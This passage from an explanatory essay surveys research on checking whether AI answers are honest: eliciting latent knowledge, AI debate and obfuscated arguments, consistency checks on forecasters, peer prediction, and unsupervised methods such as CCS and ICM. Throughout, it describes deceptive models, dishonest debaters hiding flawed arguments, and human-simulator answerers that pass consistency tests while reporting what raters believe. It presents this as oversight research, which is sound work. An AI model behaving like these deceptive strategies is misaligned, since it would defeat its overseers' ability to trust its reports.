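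"Nearly the same" is hard to define. The obvious measure is how close the predictor's internal states are, but if the predictor represents the world as a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its state and may greatly change the world it describes. Honest answers would then change abruptly too, perhaps more often than the human simulator's.

Abram Demski proposed asking what would follow if one answer were different, for example if the diamond had been stolen. Developers would make the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that produced the new answer, rerun the later steps of its computation, and ask further questions to check whether the new answers made sense together. A human simulator that looked only at an unchanged video would still describe a safe diamond, even though the questioners had specified a theft.

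The center's counterexample is a question-answerer that checks one part of the predictor's state for interference. If that part looks normal, it simulates a person as usual. If the part has changed, it treats the change as a coded description of the hypothetical and predicts what a person who knew about the hypothetical would say. The smallest change to the predictor is then one that writes the coded description into that part, and the resulting answers pass every consistency test.

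Training several question-answerers and keeping those that agree doesn't solve the problem either. It helps only if some of them are already direct translators. If training tends to produce one particular kind of human simulator, those simulators will agree with each other most. The center deliberately looks for worst cases, so its counterexamples show that these methods can fail, but not how often training would produce such strategies in practice.

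### Cross-examination in AI debate

In debate, a second AI looks for inconsistencies. The two AIs argue about whether an answer is correct, and a person judges the result. The debaters break a complicated claim into simpler ones and focus on where they disagree, until the question is easy enough for the judge to decide.

A debater can try to win by changing its account mid-argument. For example, it might treat a bridge's deck as strong when discussing lorries and as weak when explaining a crack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a remedy called cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed. At any point, one debater can erase the other's memory of the current argument and ask it whether a statement is true. The answer then counts in the main debate. The debater being questioned can't tailor its answer to its latest argument, because it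 no longer remembers that argument.

Cross-examination recreates the separation between the two provers, and in theory it has the same effect. With perfect players, ordinary debate can decide the problems in PSPACE, and debate with cross-examination can decide those in NEXP. Separation is therefore useful even when both "provers" are the same model. But the theoretical result assumes that the honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument, however much computation that takes.

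In practice, a debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Suppose one debater claims that a bridge can bear 85 tonnes and supports this with 100 calculations. One contains an error, but neither side can locate it. The opponent has good reasons to think that the limit is 65 tonnes, but if it can challenge only one calculation, chosen at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the error. Cross-examining a copy of the first debater that has no memory of the debate doesn't help, because the copy doesn't know where the error is either and will defend every calculation.

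Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared in early debate experiments without anyone designing it. It reverses the argument that lying takes more work, because the dishonest debater can produce the false argument with little computation while the honest one faces an impractical amount. The judge can't simply reject long arguments, since a correct one with 100 calculations would look much the same.

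### Making the claimant prove it

One way to avoid the problem is to require the debaters to write out the full argument in steps a person could check. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) sets out a formal model of this kind of debate. One AI claims that a computation with random steps gives the answer "yes" at least two-thirds of the time. It goes through the computation one bit at a time and states the probability of each possible next bit. A cross-examiner either accepts these probabilities, and the computation moves on, or disputes them. The judge then has to check only the disputed step, for example by sampling it repeatedly, instead of carrying out the whole computation.

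The drawback is that the argument is long. A programmer AI would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, even if the reviewer disputed only one line. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a method that narrows the dispute step by step, as ordinary debate does. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then has to pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

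In the bridge example, the estimator could give each of the 100 calculations a 99% chance of being right. If errors are independent and the conclusion needs every calculation, it has only a 37% chance of being right. To defend the conclusion, the prover has to show that some particular estimate is wrong, which it can't reliably do if it doesn't know where its own error is. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't tell apart from the correct ones, and it can do this without finding the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this takes the estimator not much more computation than the prover uses.

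This protection makes some true claims harder for honest provers to establish. If each calculation has a 99.9% chance of being right, the conclusion has a 90% chance, but the prover has to win an argument about a difference of less than one percentage point in each calculation's probability. The method therefore guarantees success only for "stable" arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. An honest prover might replace the 100 calculations with several load tests, so that no single result matters too much. For some true claims, the prover may have no feasible way to find a stable argument, and the method then rejects them.

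Brown-Cohen and colleagues have corrected an error in the definition of stability in an early version of the main theorem. In the corrected version, an honest estimator still wins on average against a dishonest prover, even when the prover's argument is unstable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which presents a newer protocol, describes the result as a way to avoid obfuscated arguments when a problem can be broken down in a sufficiently stable way.

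## How can consistency be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

Debate relies on an opponent to find contradictions, whereas a consistency check uses a program to test whether the answers fit relations that someone has worked out beforehand.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give such checks a general form. Each check pairs a relation P between inputs with a relation Q between outputs. Whenever the inputs satisfy P, the right answers must satisfy Q, whatever they are. If f(x) is the model's answer to x, the model passes when:

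P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

A football team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage. A forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of getting through has therefore made a mistake, though the check doesn't show which number is wrong. Passing the check shows much less than failing it, because a forecaster that gives a 50% chance of winning and a 90% chance of getting through would pass, but so would one that gives 1% and 2%.

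Fluri and colleagues suggest that such checks could also expose lies, assuming that a truthful model can stay consistent more easily. Their experiments don't test this assumption. The checks looked for errors of any kind, so failing one in these experiments isn't a sign of dishonesty.

### Chess, forecasts and bail

Chess programs play far better than people, so no person can say exactly what a position is worth. But even a beginner can see that certain pairs of positions must be worth the same. Fluri and colleagues used such pairs to test Leela Chess Zero, a program that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the rating if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. Nor should exchanging White's and Black's positions, playing the only legal move, or playing the move that the program rates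 best.

| Check | Positions tested | Rating differs by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchange the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but they appeared in 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%.

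Random testing can easily miss rare failures. With a deeper search than in the table, rotating or reflecting the board changed the rating by more than 0.75 in about 0.01% of random positions. A test of 1,000 random positions would have had about a 90% chance of finding no such failure. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered the positions that produced the largest contradictions, found failures of this size up to nine times as often as random testing did. Passing a test on random questions is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on questions chosen to make it fail.

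Fluri and colleagues tested whether forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were consistent in four ways. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. Rewording a question should leave the forecast unchanged. If a quantity can move only one way, its forecasts should too, so the predicted 100-metre world record shouldn't get slower over time. The forecasts should also obey Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A), which holds because both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen.

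The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 1. For an event and its opposite, this means the two probabilities add up to less than 80% or more than 120%. For the last column, the researchers told GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both together.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering the opposite question too |
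|---|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Reworded question | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| One-way quantity | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

GPT-4 was more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo, though it improved little on Bayes' rule. That row looks especially bad partly because its score is the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation, so a difference of just 0.04 counts as 0.2. Telling GPT-4 how to pass one check worked, but it did no better on the other two (last column). This matters because developers can test only a limited number of checks, so they need to know whether passing those makes a model more consistent in general.

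In a legal test on human rights, a model trained on cases from the European Court of Human Rights rarely changed its verdict when the researchers reworded a random fact. But when they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped. In a test on bail, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects based on their criminal records, and to altered versions of each suspect with clearly better or worse records. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail to the real suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record.

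Fluri and colleagues think the bail failures were relatively rare because each case had only a few features, so the model could apply a simple rule. A simple rule is usually consistent but can still be wrong, as with a judge who passes this check every time by denying bail to everyone.

### Trading against a forecaster

Fluri and colleagues measured each kind of contradiction on its own scale, which makes the scores hard to compare. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures all of them on a single scale, the profit a trader could make from the contradiction.

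Suppose a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning an election and will buy or sell, for $0.60, a ticket that pays $1 if a given candidate wins. A trader sells the forecaster one ticket for each candidate and collects $1.20. At most one candidate can win, so the trader pays out at most $1 and keeps at least $0.20. Economists call a riskless profit like this arbitrage, and it is impossible against a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent.

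In this simple version, the trader could multiply the profit by selling more tickets. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market in which trading moves the price. A trader who moves the price of an event from F to p earns log(p/F) if the event happens and log((1 − p)/(1 − F)) if it doesn't. The inconsistency score V of a set of forecasts is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee:

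V = the maximum, over all new prices, of the minimum, over all possible outcomes, of the trader's total earnings

For an event with forecast *a* whose opposite has forecast *b*, the trader does best by choosing prices that earn the same amount either way. This gives:

V(a, b) = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

If *a* and *b* add up to 1, the sum in the brackets is 1 and the profit is zero. If both are 60%, the trader moves both prices to 50% and earns log(0.5/0.6) + log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.04, whatever happens.

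When two forecasts should add up to 100%, a pair of 50% and 60% scores about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. A pair of 50% and 51% scores only 0.0001, so small fluctuations hardly count. A pair of 89% and 1% is also ten points off, but it scores 0.057 because contradictions count for more when a forecast is close to certainty.

### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

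Paleka and colleagues took questions from two forecasting websites, Metaculus and Manifold, and had a language model write others from news articles. GPT-4o then turned them into linked sets, for example by writing a question's opposite or joining two questions with "and". To avoid odd combinations, they scored how relevant the questions were to each other and kept the top 200 of 2,000 candidates for each check. Finally, they rejected sets that lacked the intended logical link. Each forecaster answered every question separately.

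The outcomes were all already known, but they were decided after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could also measure accuracy. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The table lists all ten checks. The correlations are between forecasters' inconsistency scores and their Brier scores, so a high correlation means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The failure rates are for o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on the website questions. The last column follows from the formulas.

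| Relation between the forecasts | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini failed | Always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% | passes |
| P(A) = P(A reworded) | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% | passes |
| P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% | passes |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% | passes |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% | passes |
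| P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% | passes |
| P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% | passes |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% | fails |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% | fails |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% | fails |

A forecaster that always answers 50% uses no information about the world, yet it passes seven of the ten checks. The three it fails are also the three that best predict accuracy on the news questions. This may be a coincidence, but it makes sense that a check is more informative when a forecaster can't pass it by always answering 50%.

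Over all ten checks, the correlation was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. Part of it exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. Because all these correlations are across whole forecasters, they may help a developer choose between two models, but they don't show which of one model's forecasts to believe.

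The trader's new prices are a consistent set of forecasts, so Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that uses them. For each question, it writes linked questions, gets GPT-4o-mini's answers to all of them, and reports the price to which the trader would move the original forecast. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or reliably more accurate.

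A small example suggests why. If the model gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the correction changes these to about 45% and 55%. This makes the first forecast worse and the second better if the event happens, and the reverse if it doesn't. Either way, on a logarithmic scale of accuracy, the improvement exceeds the loss by 0.01, which equals the trader's profit. Raising a forecast from 50% to 60% for an event that then happens improves accuracy by 0.18. So removing the contradiction guarantees a tiny gain across the pair, but gives no information about whether the event will happen. The corrected forecaster also answers only the original question, and its forecast for that question may be the one that got worse.

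Paleka and colleagues expect that passing a wide variety of checks would be difficult without a consistent world model. They also warn that a model trained on the checks could learn to pass them without forecasting any better. They have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so people can test how consistent a model's answers are now but can't measure how accurate they are until the questions resolve.

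### How consistent are current models?

GPT-4 and o1-mini are long out of date. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google benchmark that is a better guide to current models. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. An original question was included only if at least one of five recent models had got it wrong.

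The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family, these five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score. Weaker models were much less consistent, with gaps of up to 80 percentage points between their scores for being right at least once and for being right every time. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of wrong answers.

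This benchmark measures whether a model is consistently right, so it needs an answer key. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time would fail it but pass a consistency check. The five best models rarely failed in that way. When Kelly and colleagues counted success on any of several attempts, all five scored 100%, which means they got every question right at least once. Asking again could therefore expose many of their errors even without the answer key.

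But people can easily answer these questions, so the questions don't test the case where a model has learned to repeat raters' mistakes. To expose those mistakes, a developer would have to compare the model's answers with something other than the model's own output.

### Scoring one model by how well it predicts others

One option is to compare it with other models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt a method called peer prediction, which economists developed to get honest answers from people when nobody can check them. Several models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one of them (the target) was to give its answer, both before and after reading the answer of another (the source). The source's score is:

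log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

Suppose a model says a bridge can bear 65 tonnes, and the expert had given that answer a 20% chance. If reading a second model's answer raises the chance to 60%, the second model scores log 3, or about 1.1. If its answer is misleading and lowers the chance to 10%, it scores about −0.7. Every model takes a turn as source and as target.

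This is more than a vote for the most common answer. A model that solves a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, so its answer can help the expert predict another model's wrong answer. An answer from a model that failed is less useful for predicting a correct one.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this scoring. If all the other models answer honestly, a model can't raise its expected score by deceiving, and no other equilibrium gives a higher expected score. The proof assumes that the models and experts start with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. A second theorem shows that the result holds approximately without this assumption if the pool of models and experts is large and varied.

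In both theorems, a model can either report its own belief or distort it. A real model can also predict what raters believe and report that instead, which could score higher. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. If they answer honestly, they agree 68% of the time, and one answer provides only about 0.1 bits of information about the other. Now suppose the raters say yes half the time, and both models predict the raters' view perfectly and report it. Each answer then provides a full bit about the other, so the score is about ten times as high once the expert has learned the pattern. An expert that could also predict the raters would remove this advantage, because the models' answers would give it no new information.

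The researchers prompted some models to deceive and others to be honest, then compared peer prediction with AI judges that scored the answers directly. The judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the models were over 100 times as large as the expert. It generally worked better as this gap widened. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A weak juror has to rely on the witness, so a helpful witness and a misleading one get very different scores. The scores differ little when the juror is capable enough to work out most of the case alone.

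The pattern has exceptions. In one set of tests, an expert with 360 million parameters gave the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model a higher score than its deceptive copy on 80% of questions. But a 3-billion-parameter expert comparing honest and deceptive copies of a 7-billion-parameter model did so on only 44% of questions, which is worse than guessing.

Qiu and colleagues also used the scores for training. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, then on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The second round restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. However, only one of the four models that supplied answers for scoring was deceptive.

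Whether honest models score higher than deceptive ones depends on how many of each are in the group. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher when they made up at least half the group. With the 360-million-parameter expert, honest models still scored higher when the group was evenly split, and the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Models trained on similar ratings could easily share a falsehood, which would put the honest model in the minority.

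The correlation between average scores and accuracy also depended on the subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A high score may therefore be good evidence for a mathematical solution but poor evidence for a claim about history.

### When one model's answer surprises another

A cheaper method uses only one answer and one other model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read the first model's answer and measure how unlikely it finds each token (a word or part of a word). If the answer has T tokens and the second model gives them probabilities p₁ to p_T, the surprise is:

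exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T)

A two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 50% and 2% scores 10, the same as if each token had a probability of 10%. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B flagged the error by giving "1942" a low probability.

The method is meant to catch confident mistakes, which a model's own uncertainty can't reveal. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the second model assigned a lower probability to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time, averaged over pairs of models. The first model's uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer 59% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

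The method fails when both models make the same mistakes. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B on trivia questions, the figure fell to 42%, so wrong answers were often less surprising than right ones. Shared errors break the independence condition, and the Colombian law test showed how common they can be. A low surprise score shows only that the second model finds the answer plausible, so the method can accept a popular misconception or reject a correct answer that is unusual or unexpectedly worded.

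In every pair that Gorbett and Jana tested, the second model was at least as accurate as the first, so their results don't show whether a weak model could check a much stronger one this way. When the second model was clearly more accurate, having it answer the question and comparing the two models' answers usually worked better, though it took more computation. On school-level mathematics problems, this raised the figure from 62% to 90%.

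### Questioning a model against fixed records

Other models can share a falsehood, but a record that the model can't change doesn't depend on any model's answers. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses such records to treat a person's questioning of a model as an interactive proof, in which a checker questions a powerful prover. The model makes a claim, the person checks details of it, and the person accepts the claim once enough checks pass.

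In one example, a model claims that its conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet for this to be true, such as that no speaker has overlapping sessions. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If there are J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a correctly executed check passes with probability at most 1 − 1/J, however the model answers.

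People also make mistakes when they check. Let *q* be the highest chance that a correct check would pass a false claim, and *c* the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly. The chance that a false claim passes a round is then at most:

1 − c(1 − q)

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by this number. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out. Zhang and colleagues prove that the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever strategy the model uses.

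The number of checks needed depends on how many requirements a false claim would break. Suppose there are 100 requirements, the person does 99% of checks correctly, and δ is 5%. If a bad schedule might break only one requirement, the person needs 302 passed checks, so checking the whole list would be quicker. If any bad schedule must break at least 20, 14 checks are enough. This is why the two-prover proofs described earlier rely on an encoding that spreads each error over many places.

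More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail through human error. Even if the model always supplies the right entries, a true claim is guaranteed at least an 87% chance of being accepted with 14 checks, but only a 5% chance with 302.

With outside records, this method can catch a consistent falsehood, but somebody has to supply those records, a complete list of requirements, and a justified limit on how often a false claim passes. That is feasible for a schedule, but it's unclear what the complete list would be for a claim such as "this old bridge is safe". Merely asking the model to explain itself can help the person decide where to look, but Zhang and colleagues don't count the replies as evidence.

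The researchers also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another on difficult science and general-knowledge questions. Answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some tasks and pairs of models, but not for others. The questioning model rejected most of the wrong answers that the other model had been told to defend. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how reliably a person would carry out the checks.

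## Can true answers be found by choosing those that fit together?

A consistency check tests answers that a model has already given. Developers could also use consistency to choose the answers, by searching for the set of labels, such as "true" and "false", that fits together best. If the best-fitting labels were also correct, developers could train a model on them without any ratings.

### A statement and its negation

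Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced an early method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It uses a model's internal activity instead of its answers:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Can the bridge bear 60 tonnes? Yes" and "Can the bridge bear 60 tonnes? No".
2. Run the model on both and record its internal activity for each.
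3. Subtract the average activity of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes merely from the last word.
4. Train a probe, a small classifier that turns the activity into a probability that the statement is true.

Nobody tells the probe which statements are true. If it gives the "Yes" statement a probability of *p* and the "No" statement a probability of *q*, training lowers this loss:

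(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The consistency term on the left is zero when the two probabilities add up to 100%. A probe could achieve that by always giving both statements 50%, so the confidence term on the right rewards it for giving one of them a probability near zero.

| "Yes" is true | "No" is true | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
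| 10% | 90% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The top two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers, so the loss can't distinguish a probe that gets every question right from one that gets every question wrong. In their tests, Burns and colleagues counted whichever of the two readings was more accurate, which requires knowing some of the right answers.

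Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the model's internal activity still contained information about the right answers when its output had become less reliable.

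### Any yes-or-no feature will do

Burns and colleagues argued that few features inside a language model other than truth would satisfy these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them perfectly. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" statement 100% if the question has an even number of words and 0% if it has an odd number, and give the "No" statement the opposite. The two probabilities would always add up to 100% and one of them would always be zero, so the loss would be zero.

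The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a simple probe could detect the property. What training finds depends on which features are most prominent in the model's internal activity. The researchers therefore added distracting features to film reviews and tested whether CCS still distinguished positive reviews from negative ones.

One test added either "Banana" or "Shed", at random, to the end of both statements in each pair. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, while many of its probes identified the added word every time. A probe that only detected "Banana" would give both statements the same probability and have a high loss, so these probes must have responded to the combination of the added word and the label "positive" or "negative".

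In a more realistic test, the prompt described an expert called Alice and gave her opinion, again chosen at random, of each review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. However, Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected only whether the label matched the word after "Alice thinks it is".

A third test avoided that problem by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to identify the topic of a text. According to the examples in the prompt, Alice always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, and almost half of them gave the wrong answer about companies, as Alice would, while staying accurate on other topics.

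CCS also made much the same predictions as principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the direction in which data vary most, without checking for logical consistency. The consistency term therefore seems to have contributed little to the original results.

Adding more logical rules would exclude features such as "Banana", but not other people's beliefs, which a human simulator can report without breaking the rules. Representing these beliefs helps models predict text. In a story about children looking for biscuits that their father has already eaten, a model has to keep track of both the empty tin and what the children expect to find.

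Burns suggested in a separate essay that a model might contain only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, including features that represent the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. A developer could eliminate most of these with a few questions whose answers are known. But that wouldn't eliminate features that represent the beliefs of people like the developer, because those beliefs match the truth on every question that the developer answers correctly.

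### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a stronger method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). Its main ingredient is mutual predictability, or how well a model can predict each label in a set from all the others. The model sees the other questions with their labels as examples in its prompt. The score for a set of labels is:

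α × (sum of log P(label, given all the other labelled examples)) − number of contradictions

The constant α, usually 50, sets the relative weight of the two parts. Simple rules define what counts as a contradiction. Two different final answers to a mathematics problem can't both be correct, and if response A is better than response B, B isn't better than A.

Suppose there are two mathematics problems, each with two solutions that reach different answers, and the model predicts each correct label with 90% probability from the other three. The correct labels then score 50 × 4 × log 0.9, or about −21. If the model gives each label in a random labelling 50% probability, that labelling scores about −139. But labelling all four solutions true is also a simple pattern. If the model predicts each of those labels with 99% probability, they score about −2 before the deduction for contradictions. There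 are two contradictions, and the formula counts each twice, so the final score is about −6, which is still higher than the score for the correct labels.

Wen and colleagues found that the deduction alone did leave many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example, favouring those with logical links to examples that already have labels, and give it the label that the model finds most likely.
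3. If this contradicts an existing label, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keep the pair with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by *d*, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where *T* starts at 10 and falls as the search continues.

Accepting some changes that lower the score helps the search escape from a poor set of labels. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step, but only 2% after a thousand steps. The search can also return to an example and change its label, so poor initial labels don't necessarily lead to a poor result. When all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one task fell only moderately.

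The table compares Llama models trained on ICM's labels with Llama models trained on other labels. The tasks were checking solutions to school-level mathematics problems, separating true answers from common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the better of two chatbot responses (Alpaca), and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Task | ICM's labels | Correct or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
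|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct) | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct) | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Better response | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct) | 77.0% | not tested |

ICM nearly matched the correct labels on all three tasks where the researchers made that comparison. The gender task is especially relevant to rater-pleasing, because people guessed right only 60% of the time. ICM reached 80%, which it could not have done by recovering people's guesses. On the chatbot task, though, the "right" answer was whatever most of four human raters preferred, so ICM's advantage there means that it predicted the majority of raters better than labels from single raters did.

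Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The method labelled 5,000 pairs of responses, and a reward model trained on those labels then guided the assistant's training. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. These scores came from another reward model, so they measure how good the responses seemed rather than how true they were.

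### Where the method fails

ICM can find only concepts that are already salient to the model. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues tested whether ICM could label poems according to an invented preference for those that mention the sun. It did no better than chance, because nothing in the question "which poem is better?" suggests that mentioning the sun matters.

Logical rules mattered less than mutual predictability. Without the rules, accuracy on the misconceptions task fell only moderately, but on the chatbot task the search nearly always ended up giving everything the same label. ICM's labels also trained models better than equally accurate labels whose mistakes were random. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels match the model's understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes would also be hard to detect, because a mistake that follows from a general misunderstanding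 is consistent with the other labels.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods came close to ICM's results. In one, the model labelled some examples, then labelled them again with its first labels in the prompt. On the chatbot task, showing the model a single example with a random label worked almost as well as showing it several correctly labelled ones. The original tasks may therefore have been easy for any method that got the model to understand the question.

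They also had trouble reproducing ICM. In their run on the chatbot task, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Someone without the right answers wouldn't have known when to stop.

The high score on misconceptions may be partly an artefact. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule for that task used the answer key to decide which responses must share a label. For one question about European cities, all the responses had the same correct label, even though they contradicted each other. If the model correctly labelled one false, the rule made it label the others false too.

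### The most probable set of answers

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as:

log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂, given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃, given a₁ and a₂) + …

This equals the logarithm of the joint probability that the model assigns to all the answers. ICM's score is similar, but the model predicts each answer from all the others, not just the earlier ones.

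In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody uses it on only one of them. The other 70% are split equally between four combinations, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, with 17.5% each. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers (35% to 30%), and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries. But the most probable pair of answers is mayonnaise for both. Choosing the most coherent set can therefore change answers that looked best on their own.

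Coherence is also a measure of description length. With an ideal code based on the model's predictions, a set with probability *P* takes −log₂ *P* bits, so the mayonnaise pair takes 1.7 bits and the mustard and ketchup pair takes 2.5. Maximising coherence means choosing the set with the shortest description. This is a form of regularisation, a penalty on complicated rules that stops a learner from fitting chance patterns in its data.

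The mathematical guarantees need some questions with known right answers. Suppose there are *N* of these, drawn at random, and a learner picks the set of answers that best combines accuracy on them with a short description. If the full set of true answers takes *b* bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's accuracy is at least:

1 − √((4b + 2.9 + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

With 10,000 known answers and δ = 5%, this guarantees 80% accuracy if the truth takes 100 bits to describe, 37% if it takes 1,000, and nothing if it takes 2,500. The method therefore works best when the model already assigns a fairly high joint probability to the true answers.

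The paper's central result, Theorem 5.5, concerns which model to use for measuring description length. Let *Q* be the distribution that the right answers come from and *P* the model's distribution. The theorem gives a lower limit on accuracy, which falls as this quantity rises:

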